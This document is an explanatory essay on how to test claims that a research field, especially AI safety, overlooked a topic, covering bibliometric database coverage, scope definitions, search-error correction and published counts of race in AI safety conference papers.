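# How to Establish That a Research Field Overlooked a Topic

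## What it means for a research field to overlook a topic

A research field overlooks a topic when it gives the topic little or no attention because its members have not noticed it. Attention here means the share of the field's papers, people or money that goes to the topic. Critics have made this charge against medicine, which for a long time did little work on rare diseases, and more recently against AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The charge is easy to make but hard to check, because an absence of papers does not show why nobody wrote them. A field may also publish nothing on a topic that half its members have considered and decided not to pursue, in which case it has in a sense neglected the topic but has not overlooked it.

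AI safety is accused of overlooking topics partly because its institutions, funders and best-known researchers cluster in a few hubs. In a forum post, *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, writes that the canonical texts come from Oxford and Berkeley and the conferences take place in San Francisco and London. A community like that has probably missed something, but it is harder to tell whether it missed a particular topic, and published claims tend to leave out the information a reader would need to check.

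Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe two risks of AI assistants, deskilling (people losing abilities they no longer practise) and addiction, as "largely overlooked by the GenAI industry and technical community". The claim is fairly specific, since it names its topics and rests on company documents and conference papers from 2022 to 2025, but it is inconsistent about who overlooked them. In the abstract it is the AI safety and alignment literature; in the introduction it is the companies and engineers who build generative AI, and the two groups may not have the same gaps. *Brainrot* also says that academia and the media gave both risks considerable attention.

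A claim about a region is harder to define precisely. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that African perspectives "have not been meaningfully integrated into global debates and processes regarding AI safety". Debates and processes include summits and government institutes as well as research. The sentence gives no threshold for "meaningfully" and doesn't compare Africa with other regions. An African perspective could mean a paper by someone working in Africa, a paper by an African working elsewhere, or a paper by anyone about African conditions. The choice affects which papers a search finds. The paper presents its authors as researchers and practitioners from Africa, but several list Oxford, Cambridge or Luxembourg as their institution, so a search by institution would count them under Europe.

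Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, writes that the agenda is "increasingly measuring one category of risk while overlooking others". It measures model risk, meaning what a system is capable of, such as deceiving its testers or helping with a biological attack. It overlooks deployment risk, which arises when an institution puts a system to use. For example, a credit score might shut informal workers out of finance, or a medical translation tool might fail in a language nobody tested. The agenda she describes consists largely of the tests that government safety institutes run and the subjects that diplomats discuss, so it could overlook credit scoring even if researchers had written many papers about it.

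All three claims may be true, but testing any of them first requires specifying the field, the topic, the years, and the comparison.

### Five claims in one

Even with those blanks filled in, a sentence such as "AI safety overlooked deskilling" can mean five things, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The field published little on the topic. | A search of the field's papers turns up many, or a share close to that of topics the field plainly did study. |
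| The field published less than the topic deserved. | On a measure of importance that both sides accept, the topic's share of papers equals or exceeds its share of importance. |
| The field's members did not know of the topic. | A letter, talk, memo or post from the time in which a member discusses it. |
| Someone outside the field raised it first. | An earlier statement of the same idea by a member, or proof that the supposed outsider already belonged to the field. |
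| Without that person the topic would have stayed unnoticed. | Signs that other people were arriving at the same point on their own. |

The claim about volume is the most modest because it requires only a rule for which papers belong to the field (a scope definition), not a view about what matters. However, a narrow enough rule can create a gap by itself.

To say that a topic got less attention than it deserved, a critic also needs a standard for how much it deserved. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that build up over a long history of use. This happens when assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs. The paper objects to taking harms less seriously because they are less visible, though it does not rank slow harms above existential ones. The objection is reasonable, but it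 doesn't specify how much attention would be enough, so no count of papers could refute it.

Critics can also judge neglect by opposing standards. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, reports that African governments address disinformation, bias and data privacy, while the structural risks of advanced AI are "largely absent from the policy conversation". The essay faults the governments for this omission, whereas Orembo criticizes the global agenda for dwelling on advanced models. Both could be right about how much attention each topic gets. A search can't settle which side has its priorities wrong, because that depends on how the reader ranks the risks.

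A single memo can refute the strict claim that no member of the field knew of the topic. People who make this claim usually weaken it to "hardly anyone knew", which one memo cannot refute and which requires evidence about many members. It helps to reserve the word "awareness" for cases where at least some members knew of the topic, whether or not they wrote about it. Awareness in this sense rules out blindness, but it does not show that the field took the topic seriously.

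Priority means being first to state an idea or report a finding. Orembo makes roughly this type of claim when she writes that civil society groups "often encounter deployment harms long before they appear in formal reporting systems". This is plausible, but priority belongs to whoever first described the harm as a general risk, and a group can encounter a harm without doing that. Testing for priority would require dated statements from both sides, and a small organisation dealing with one family's welfare claim may have had no reason to write one.

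Being first is also weak evidence that the outsider made a difference. An outsider can publish three weeks before two other groups report the same thing, which historians call multiple discovery, or can publish second and still change the field because nobody had read the earlier statement. Counterfactual attribution means working out how events would have gone without a given person or group. When people say that outsiders saw something first, they often mean that the topic would otherwise have stayed unnoticed. That claim is the hardest of the five to support, because nobody can rerun history and the evidence is always indirect.

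### Four states behind the same silence

Suppose a careful search finds no papers on a topic. At least four different situations could have produced that result.

Perhaps nobody in the field knew about the topic. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) calls this nescience, a term from the sociologist Matthias Gross. It means an unknown unknown, the condition that makes a real surprise possible.

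A topic can also be missing from the public record even though some people know about it. In March 2020, the Eticas Foundation, which audits AI systems, delivered an audit report on a Latin American government's child-welfare system. The system scored 3.9 million children for risk, and the auditors found that in practice it detected poverty. The report was never published. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) described the findings for the first time six years later, without naming the country. Until then, a search of the public record would have found no sign of them.

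Fear can have the same effect as confidentiality. For one of the four studies that Frickel and colleagues bring together, interviewers asked 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they had decided against. Formal bans explained some of these decisions, but more often the researchers had heard about a colleague who got into trouble and took it as a warning. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because the abstinence movement had made the idea taboo. The interviewers chose disciplines to show the range of such experiences, so the study doesn't measure how common they are. It does show that a field's experts can know exactly which study is missing.

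In other cases, people have written about the topic but few in the field have read their work. The Ibadan post is an example. A commenter replied with a list of existing African work on AI safety, including the paper by Segun and colleagues. The author agreed and revised the diagnosis to say that the work existed but was "not visible enough" to the wider community. Something similar can happen between neighbouring fields. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), safety tests rarely cover problems that are well documented in research on robustness and ethics, such as systems failing on data unlike their training data. The people designing the tests may not have read that research, or they may have read it and left those problems out.

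Finally, the field may have known about the topic and judged it less urgent, or somebody else's job. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that this is how AI safety treats racism against Black people, and that the topic's place outside the field's scope "is not an accident". Part of their evidence is a 2023 interview in which *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, about the risks of language models that the researcher Timnit Gebru had raised. Hinton replied that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". His reply is good evidence that one prominent scientist knew about bias and ranked it lower. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's further argument that the field's priorities have intellectual roots in eugenics.

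Chalkidis and Søgaard call deskilling and addiction "overlooked" in their title, but they explain the gap mostly in the same way. They list five causes, none of which requires anyone to have been unaware of the risk: legal compliance, corporate incentives, the difficulty of detecting slow psychological harm, a preference for easy problems, and industry's pull on academic research. They say the list rests heavily on their own perception.

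A field is blind to a topic only if none of its members knew about it. In the other states, at least one member had noticed the topic, and the failure came later, in publishing, reading or (if the critics are right) judgement. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A blind field needs people who will look elsewhere, while unread work needs translation, indexing or a better-connected author. A field that has set a topic aside needs an argument about priorities, and more information may not help. If only outsiders wrote about a topic and no member of the field read them, the case is borderline, but the field was still blind even though the knowledge was in print.

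Writers easily confuse these states. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, says that safety frameworks "frequently overlook" the lived experience of many communities, and in the next sentence calls this a "systemic exclusion". "Overlook" suggests that nobody noticed, while "systemic exclusion" suggests that a system kept people out. A large field can be in several states at once, so the two claims may be consistent, but each needs its own evidence.

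### Undone science

In sociology, Frickel and colleagues define undone science as research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society organisations often identify as deserving more work.

Their clearest case concerns the air around oil refineries and chemical plants. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators took 24-hour samples every sixth day and compared the results with legal limits, which in Louisiana are averages over eight hours or a year. People living next to the plants worried about the short bursts of pollution when a plant has an accident or burns off gas. From the mid-1990s, activists measured these bursts with cheap samplers called buckets, which collect air for a few minutes. Officials replied, correctly, that a few minutes of air cannot show a breach of a limit defined as an average, but this did not answer the residents'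 question about short bursts. In Norco, Louisiana, bucket results prompted Shell Chemical to start its own monitoring in 2002, but that programme was also designed to measure long-term averages, so it did not show the peaks.

The concept's strength is that someone has named the gap. The Louisiana residents could say what was missing (short-term peaks), from which body of work (regulatory air monitoring) and compared with what (day-long averages). Most claims about AI safety are much less specific. Naming a gap can also help to close it. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, a study of civil society's part in steering technology, credits patient associations with drawing medical and political attention to long-neglected rare diseases.

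The concept of undone science leaves out gaps that nobody has spotted, because it covers known unknowns rather than unknown unknowns, as a 2015 review, *Undone science and social movements*, puts it. Frickel and colleagues concede something similar when they write that important gaps can stay "implicit and unarticulated" until a challenger turns up, and a challenger may never turn up. At a British breast cancer charity that one of the team studied over several years, very few of the women involved wanted a say in what the scientists researched, and some thought it would be improper. Only a marginal part of the breast cancer movement took up environmental causes of the disease. Without that part, the gap would have been just as large, but nobody would have pointed it out. A list of undone science therefore depends partly on who was organised enough to complain.

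A complaint that research is "undone" also does not resolve the dispute over whether the topic deserves study. Frickel and colleagues, again using Gross's terms, note that a movement can see a gap as "nonknowledge", an unknown worth pursuing, while researchers see the same gap as "negative knowledge", which they think is dangerous or not worth the trouble to pursue.

### The written record

Most tests of these claims start from publications, which bibliographic databases list in searchable catalogues. A typical record gives the title, authors, institutions, date and place of publication, and often a summary and a list of works cited. The database's operators choose which journals and conferences to include, so a topic that people write about mainly elsewhere will look neglected.

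A citation shows that the author knew an earlier work existed, though people do copy references to works they have not read. A missing citation shows less, because the author may never have come across the work, or may have read it and thought it irrelevant.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post publicly before peer review, in which other specialists vet it for a journal or conference. Galdon Clavell and Magaard released their account of the unpublished audits as a preprint. Preprints matter for questions of priority because their dates can fall months before formal publication, and some never reach a journal.

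A field also has an informal literature: blog and forum posts, newsletters, recorded talks, and reports that organisations put on their own websites. A lot of the thinking in AI safety happens there. Silva and Oduro describe a community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. The exchange under the Ibadan post is part of this literature, so a search limited to conference papers would miss both the original complaint and the comment that corrected it.

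## Counting how many papers a field has published on a topic

The claim that a field published little on a topic is the easiest of the five to test, because a researcher can count the papers. The researcher chooses a corpus (the set of documents to search), defines the scope, searches for papers on the topic, and checks how often the search goes wrong. The result is the topic's share of the field's papers, with a range of uncertainty. Mistakes at the start are the hardest to repair, because no search can find a paper that isn't in the corpus.

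### Choosing the corpus

For decades most counts relied on Web of Science and Scopus, two commercial databases weighted heavily towards English-language work. OpenAlex, which the non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022, is free and much broader. According to *Presence and visibility of local journals in international scientific databases*, a study of more than 75,000 journals in OpenAlex, the two commercial databases represent most local journals poorly, whatever their field or language.

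Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, compared the languages of papers from 2000 to 2020 in two databases. By the databases' own labels, 96% of papers in Web of Science and 75% in OpenAlex were in English. To check OpenAlex's labels, the team sampled 6,836 articles, with a quota for each language so that languages with fewer papers would be included. Fourteen coders looked up the full texts and established the language of 5,747 articles. After correcting for the labeling errors they found, the team estimated that about 68% of the papers in OpenAlex were in English.

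Many of the errors arose because OpenAlex guessed a paper's language from its abstract, or from its title if it had no abstract, and many papers in other languages have an English abstract. About 3% of the articles labelled English were really in Chinese. That hardly affects the English total, but it amounts to an estimated 5.5 million articles, and OpenAlex held nearly twice as many Chinese articles as it had labelled Chinese. It held almost three times as many Russian articles as it had labelled Russian, so anyone who filtered for Russian papers on a topic would have missed most of them. OpenAlex has since replaced its language detector in a rebuild called Walden, launched in November 2025, so these error rates apply to earlier counts.

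Better labels don't help with papers that are missing from the database. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, searched OpenAlex for the 1,987 journals on a standard list of core Chinese-language journals. They found 37% of the journals and, within those, 24% of the articles. If the missing journals publish about as many articles as the others, OpenAlex holds roughly one in eleven of the articles in China's core journals. Coverage also varies by subject. OpenAlex lists 70% of the journals in biology, 34% in industrial technology (the Chinese library class that includes computing) and 15% in politics and law. A topic that Chinese lawyers wrote about would look more neglected than one that Chinese biologists wrote about, even if both groups had published the same number of papers.

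Coverage can also change from year to year, which can mislead anyone trying to show that a field came to a topic late or dropped it. In OpenAlex, China's output of papers labelled as English climbs until it matches that of the United States in 2011, then falls steeply until 2016. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found no such hump in Web of Science or Scopus. They traced it to the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest bibliographic database, which supplied 60% to 70% of OpenAlex's papers from China between 2003 and 2011 but almost none by 2016. Without those papers, the hump disappears. A topic that Chinese researchers had worked on steadily could therefore seem, in OpenAlex, to peak in 2011 and then collapse.

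The total used to calculate a topic's share can change even for years long past. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex's records for 2018 to 2024 before and after the rebuild. The total grew from about 60 million to 107 million, partly because it now includes 6.4 million entries from a registry of physical research samples. A topic with the same number of papers before and after would have lost 44% of its share. Records from repositories, the online archives where researchers deposit their work, rose by 540%, and records filed under conferences fell by 42%. The number of journal articles rose by only about 1%, although journals went from 61% of all records to 35%. It therefore helps to restrict the count to one type of document and to give the date of the database version. This is not quite enough for computer science, where conferences matter as much as journals, because the number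 of conference records also changed.

Comparing databases can catch some of these problems, but keeping only the papers that appear in both is a mistake. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) examined roughly 5.9 million articles and reviews that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. About 99% were in English, and OpenAlex labelled only 394 as Chinese. A researcher who kept only the overlap to get clean records would have discarded nearly everything in other languages.

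Searches by region can also miss papers, because they usually rely on the authors' institutions. OpenAlex links only 44% of the Chinese articles in Zhang and colleagues' study to an institution. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) describes a similar problem for Africa, where the papers that OpenAlex holds and the commercial databases lack are the most likely to have no institution attached. These papers are the main reason to use OpenAlex for such a question, but a search for African institutions would miss many of them.

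Most of the informal literature on AI safety is not in any of the three databases. A researcher can add it by hand, but has to do so for every topic in the comparison, because adding only the posts about the supposedly neglected topic would inflate its share.

### What a count in English misses

Conservation biologists have measured how much writing on their subject an English-only search would miss. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, searched Google Scholar in 16 languages and found that 35.6% of 75,513 documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014 were not in English. That figure covers documents of every kind, so it doesn't show whether English-speaking conservationists were missing anything useful.

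In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) used a stricter criterion, looking only for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works, such as putting up nest boxes or relocating animals. They recruited 38 native speakers of 16 languages, all with at least some university training in a relevant subject. These readers scanned the title and abstract of every paper in 326 journals, going back ten years in some of the longest-running ones. For comparison, the team used Conservation Evidence, a database whose staff had already screened more than 330 English-language journals by the same criteria.

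The readers screened 419,679 papers, and the team found 1,234 studies in other languages, compared with 4,412 in English. An English-only count would therefore have missed about 22% of the combined total. The missing studies also covered places and species that the English ones did not. When the team divided the world map into cells of two degrees by two, studies in other languages came from 353 cells, 238 of which had no English study. They added 217 bird species to those covered in English, an increase of 32%, but only nine amphibian species, an increase of 5%.

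In 10 of the 16 languages, the studies used significantly less robust designs than English-language studies from countries where English is not an official language, so English readers may have been missing mainly weak studies. But for some species and places, a weak study in another language may be the only evidence available, and even a weak study shows that somebody was working on the topic.

The team had identified 465 journals but had enough readers for only 326. To check whether those 326 were enough, they ranked the journals in each language by the percentage of their papers that qualified. In every language except Hungarian, many of the journals they had read contained almost nothing relevant, which suggests that further journals would have added little. The same check would work for any corpus that a researcher builds journal by journal. The 22% figure is harder to apply to other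 fields, because conservation depends on local species and sites, and practitioners often publish in their first language.

### Deciding which papers belong to the field

A corpus usually contains papers from outside the field, so the researcher needs to define which papers count. AI safety has no authoritative journal or database category that supplies a definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote its own for a public tool that tracks research trends. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal adverse side effects, under real-world conditions. The definition includes robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with human values. It normally excludes most work on privacy, as well as research agendas and theoretical arguments about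 what fairness means.

The definition also leaves out side effects that do not follow "directly and proximately" from what a system does. ETO gives the example of an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government. Of the topics in the previous section, biased credit scoring, which Orembo says the global agenda overlooks, would count as AI safety research. But deskilling builds up over years of use, so a coder could reasonably treat it as an indirect effect. A count might then find almost no AI safety papers on deskilling because the definition had excluded them.

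ETO had reasonable grounds for drawing the line there, since it needed a rule that its staff could apply consistently, and it tells users to treat its figures as estimates. But it is a mistake for a critic or defender of the field to borrow such a rule without noticing that it settles the question in advance. Defining the field by authors or venues avoids this problem because it counts a safety researcher's paper on deskilling, but it also counts that researcher's papers on every other subject.

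The count also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Fifty papers on a topic make up 5% of a field of 1,000 papers and 0.5% of a field of 10,000, so critics and defenders of the field can each choose the definition that suits their case. The best way to prevent this is to fix the rule for which papers belong to the field before looking at the topic, then repeat the count with a narrower and a wider rule. If the topic looks neglected under only one of the rules, the finding is mostly a result of the definition.

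### Finding the papers on the topic

The simplest method is a keyword search. *Exploring Topics in Bibliometric Research Through Citation Networks and Semantic Analysis* (2021) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science for words beginning with "bibliometr", "scientometr" or "informetr", and retrieved 20,268 articles. A keyword search works well for a field with a distinctive name that its members use.

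Keyword searches miss papers that use other words for the topic. A paper on deskilling may instead refer to eroding clinical judgement or overreliance on automation. The problem is worst for the earliest papers on a topic, which often predate its name and matter most to a claim that nobody had noticed it. Searches for words with several meanings also return irrelevant papers. A search for "alignment" finds papers on comparing DNA sequences as well as papers on AI. Amano and colleagues did without search terms partly because terms would have limited them to the kinds of conservation measure they could think of in advance. As a result, people had to look at more than 400,000 papers.

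Citation clustering groups papers by their citations rather than by keywords. The analyst links two papers when one cites the other, and an algorithm then divides the network into groups with dense links within them and sparse links between them. The analyst names each group after its most common terms or best-connected papers. The result is a science map, an overview of what a body of literature is about. The literature may still cover a topic that doesn't appear on the map.

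In *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) tested such maps on 2.9 million biomedical papers from 2013 to 2017, which an earlier team had clustered both by citations and by similarity of wording. To identify the papers on each of 10,191 topics independently of the clusters, they used the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. For each topic, they selected the clusters with the most papers on it, taking enough clusters to cover a quarter, half or three quarters of the topic's papers. They then counted those clusters and measured their purity, the fraction of papers in them that were about the topic.

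Science maps were best at grouping papers about the same disease and worst at grouping papers about the same place. In the maps based on citations, places ranked last under all 45 combinations of settings. This is probably because someone who studies malaria in Kenya cites other work on malaria more than other work on Kenya, so papers about a country end up scattered by subject. A science map is therefore a poor way to test the claim that a field overlooked Africa, since that claim is partly about a place.

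A different problem is that small topics can go unlabeled on these maps. Each paper belongs to only one cluster, even if it deals with several topics, and the clusters are big. The citation maps came in three levels of detail, with median cluster sizes of 7,615, 878 and 88 papers. Bascur and colleagues left out topics with 500 papers or fewer, so their results don't measure how small topics fare. But suppose a topic has 60 papers, all in the same cluster of 878. They make up 7% of the cluster, and the analyst will probably name it after the other 93%, leaving the topic without a label even though its papers are on the map.

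A finer map helps only if the 60 papers are linked to one another. Early papers on a neglected topic may not be, because their authors may not have known of each other. Many papers also enter the database without their reference lists, so citation clustering has few links to work with. This problem is worst for work from outside the major research hubs. In OpenAlex, 93% of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues examined had no reference lists. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* reports that references were missing entirely for 57% of articles from the Global South that fell below the median for both institutional prestige and journal impact.

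Topic models use only the words in the papers. The best-known type, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each paper as a mixture of topics. A paper on hospital software might be 60% medicine, 30% machine learning and 10% law. Unlike a cluster map, this lets a paper belong to several topics. But the analyst normally has to choose the number of topics beforehand. With 50 topics for 10,000 papers, giving a subject with 60 papers its own topic would barely improve the model's fit, so those papers will usually be merged into a larger topic. With 500 topics, the subject may appear, along with many groups of words that nobody can interpret. A topic may therefore be missing from the output only because the analyst chose too small a number.

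More recently, researchers have given language models a written definition of the topic and had them classify each paper from its title and abstract. This largely solves the problem of vocabulary, since a good model can classify a paper about eroding clinical judgement as one about deskilling. However, the model's mistakes tend to be systematic. If it interprets a borderline phrase too broadly, it will probably do so across the whole corpus, whereas the mistakes of 20 human readers partly cancel out. A new version of the model, or a small change in the instructions, can also shift the count. The count is also limited to the papers the researcher chooses to classify. ETO trained an older kind of classifier to apply its definition of AI safety, then ran it only on articles in English.

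### Correcting the count for errors

All of these methods miss some relevant papers and include some irrelevant ones. Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that a search finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it leaves out. A researcher who has estimates of both can correct the count for these errors.

The flagged papers come from two sources. If p is the true share of papers on the topic, the search correctly flags a fraction equal to sensitivity × p. It also wrongly flags a fraction equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). The observed share is the sum of the two, and solving for p gives:

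true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It applies only if the denominator is positive, meaning that the search does better than chance.

Suppose a field has 10,000 papers and a search flags 100 of them, an observed share of 1%. If the search has a specificity of 0.995 and a sensitivity of 0.70, the corrected share is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.695 = 0.0072, or about 72 papers on the topic. The search found 50 of those 72 and missed 22. The other 50 papers it flagged were not about the topic.

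Even at a specificity of 0.995, half the flagged papers were irrelevant. Irrelevant papers vastly outnumber relevant ones, so a tiny error rate among them produces many false hits. Small changes in specificity therefore make a large difference, as the table shows for the same 100 flagged papers and the same sensitivity.

| Specificity | Estimated number of papers on the topic |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 143 |
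| 0.999 | 129 |
| 0.995 | 72 |
| 0.992 | 29 |
| 0.990 | 0 |

If the estimated specificity is below 0.990, the formula gives a negative number. At that specificity, the search should have produced more than 100 false hits, so the estimate is probably too low for this corpus.

Estimating specificity this precisely takes a lot of reading. If a researcher checks 1,000 irrelevant papers and finds that the search wrongly flagged five, the best estimate of specificity is 0.995, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.988 to 0.998. Applying the formula across that interval gives anywhere from zero to about 120 papers on the topic.

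With only 100 flagged papers, it is easier to read them all. If 50 are relevant, the researcher can divide 50 by the sensitivity of 0.70 to estimate a total of about 71, without knowing the specificity. Amano and colleagues used a similar approach. They told their readers to keep any paper they were unsure about, and experienced assessors then checked every candidate. This removes most false hits but doesn't recover relevant papers the readers missed, so their count of 1,234 is more likely to be too low than too high, as they acknowledge.

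Sensitivity is harder to estimate. In the example, 22 relevant papers are among the 9,900 that the search did not flag, so someone reading unflagged papers at random would find about one relevant paper in every 450. A more practical method is usually to take a list of relevant papers compiled another way, such as the bibliography of a review article, and count how many the search finds. But such lists favour well-known papers, and a search probably finds those more easily than obscure ones, which would make the estimate of sensitivity too high and the corrected count too low.

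The formula also assumes that error rates are the same throughout the corpus, which is rarely true across languages. English keywords might find 70% of the relevant papers in English and almost none in Korean, so an average rate would be wrong for both. It is better to correct each language separately and then add the results. Céspedes and colleagues did roughly this when they corrected OpenAlex's language shares. They measured the errors within each labelled language, then weighted the results by how many articles carried that label.

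Errors can also distort comparisons between topics. If a search has the same error rates for a topic with 20 papers and another with 200, it might flag about 64 papers for the smaller topic and 189 for the larger. The larger topic would then appear to have about three times as many papers, when it really has ten times as many. False hits thus make a neglected topic look less neglected than it is. Missed papers make it look more neglected if the search misses a larger share of the papers on that topic, as may well happen when the topic has no settled name.

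### What a count of zero shows

If a researcher reads n papers chosen at random from the field's literature and none is about the topic, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the topic makes up less than about 3/n of the literature. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the topic's true share is p, the chance that none of the n papers is about it is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a limit very close to 3/n. The limit is 1% after 300 papers with no hits and 0.03% after 10,000.

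The limit accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. It assumes that the researcher would recognise any relevant paper in the sample, but an automated search often misses some. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the limit rises to about 4.3/n, and with a sensitivity of 0.10, to 30/n. If papers on the topic use none of the search terms, the sensitivity is zero and the count sets no limit, because it would be zero even if the field had published hundreds of them. The limit also applies only to the literature that was randomly sampled, so zero hits in 10,000 papers from English-language journals sets no limit for papers in Portuguese.

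A count of zero can be suspicious. A search with a specificity of 0.995 should return about 50 false hits from 10,000 papers, even if none of them covers the topic. If it returns no hits, either the specificity is much higher than the researcher thought or the search is faulty, perhaps because of a mistyped term.

### Checking the readers and the search

All of these corrections rest on a set of papers that people have labelled by hand, and people disagree. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

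kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when two readers agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

For rare topics, kappa can be much lower than the percentage of agreement. Suppose two readers check the same 1,000 papers and each marks 10 as relevant, but only 5 papers are on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on the 985 that neither marked, which is 99% agreement. But two people who each marked 10 papers at random would agree about 98% of the time, because almost every paper would go unmarked by both. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49. Reporting only the 99% would hide that each reader marked just half of the papers the other did. If each reader had marked half the papers, the same 99% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.98, so kappas are hard to compare between topics of very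 different size.

A high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right, because two people with the same training can make the same mistakes, and two runs of the same language model almost certainly will. If the question is whether a field failed to recognise a topic, it makes sense to include at least one reader from outside the field and to look at the papers the readers disagreed on as well as the score.

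A positive control tests the whole procedure at once. The researcher takes a topic that the field is known to have studied, applies the same corpus, scope definition and search method, and counts how many of the known papers turn up. If the procedure finds 9 out of 10 known papers, finding none on the disputed topic is evidence that the field has published little or nothing on it, but that evidence is very weak if the procedure finds only 3 out of 10.

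Amano and colleagues used a related test to train their readers. Each had to screen 51 English-language papers, 14 of which met the criteria, and explain every decision. This checked whether the readers could recognise a relevant study, but not whether the right journals were on the list, which a full positive control would also check.

The control topic has to be about as hard to find as the disputed one. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system, would be a poor control for deskilling. It has a standard name and appears at large technical conferences, so almost any search will find it. A better control would be a topic of similar size and age that researchers describe in varied terms and publish on in scattered places. The list of known papers should come from somewhere other than the database under test, because a list drawn from that database would omit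 any papers it lacks. Even a good control cannot be as obscure as the disputed topic might be, because the researcher must already know about the control papers.

### Reporting the share

In the example of 10,000 papers, stating only that 1% of the field's papers deal with the topic would be misleading. A fair report would include the database and its version date, the languages and document types, and the scope definition. It would also include both the 100 papers flagged by the search and the corrected estimate of about 72, or 0.7%.

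The range around that estimate depends on what the researcher counts as uncertain. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, and the 10,000 papers were a random sample of a larger literature, the 95% interval would run from about 44 to 100 papers. If the specificity is instead estimated from a check of 1,000 papers, the interval widens to at least 0 to 120. Reading all the flagged papers narrows it again and takes perhaps a day. Neither interval accounts for papers missing from the database, which could be the largest source of error for work in poorly covered languages. The only remedy is to search elsewhere, as Amano and colleagues did.

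## What counts of AI safety papers have found

Published counts of the AI safety literature vary widely. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, whereas ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates about 45,000 articles. They searched different databases, covered different years, and defined AI safety differently. A topic can therefore be almost absent from one count and common in another.

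### Race in conference papers

The count most relevant to a charge of neglect comes from Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI safety places racism against Black people outside its scope. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Machine learning conferences published 76.5% of these papers, conferences on natural language processing (how computers handle human language) 21.1%, and ethics conferences 2.5%. They included only main-track conference papers, which excludes workshop papers, journal articles, preprints, and papers from the separate tracks that some conferences run for datasets and benchmarks.

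Language models then sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read every title and abstract and assigned each paper to AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. The first stage kept 8,374 papers. In the second stage, another version of the model followed much longer instructions to decide whether safety or ethics was a main goal of each paper. It also recorded the paper's topic, methods and evidence, the harms it mentions, and how it treats race. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

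Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. One of the other two presents a way of interpreting image generators and applies it to bias. The other draws on Indigenous knowledge systems to discuss how to control highly advanced AI. None of the eight names Black or African-diaspora communities, whereas 77 ethics papers do.

Silva and Oduro stated three expectations in advance and specified what result would contradict each. They drew on the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of man as if he represented all humanity.

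One expectation was that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences that publish safety research. It would have been contradicted if such research had risen along with safety research at the machine learning and language conferences. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while ethics papers focusing on race grew from 17 (0.24%) to 69 (0.34%). The three ethics conferences published 55% of all race-focused papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that the expectation held. It probably did, but they hadn't said how large a rise would count against it, and the number of race-focused papers quadrupled.

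They also expected safety researchers to rely on measurements of models. They would have been wrong if safety papers had drawn on research participants, deployed systems or audits about as often as ethics papers did. Data from participants appeared in 1.1% of safety papers and 9.8% of ethics papers, studies of deployed systems in 0.8% and 4.8%, and audits in 0.4% and 4.9%. The definition of safety accounts for some of this difference, because it covers work on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, much of which consists of experiments on models.

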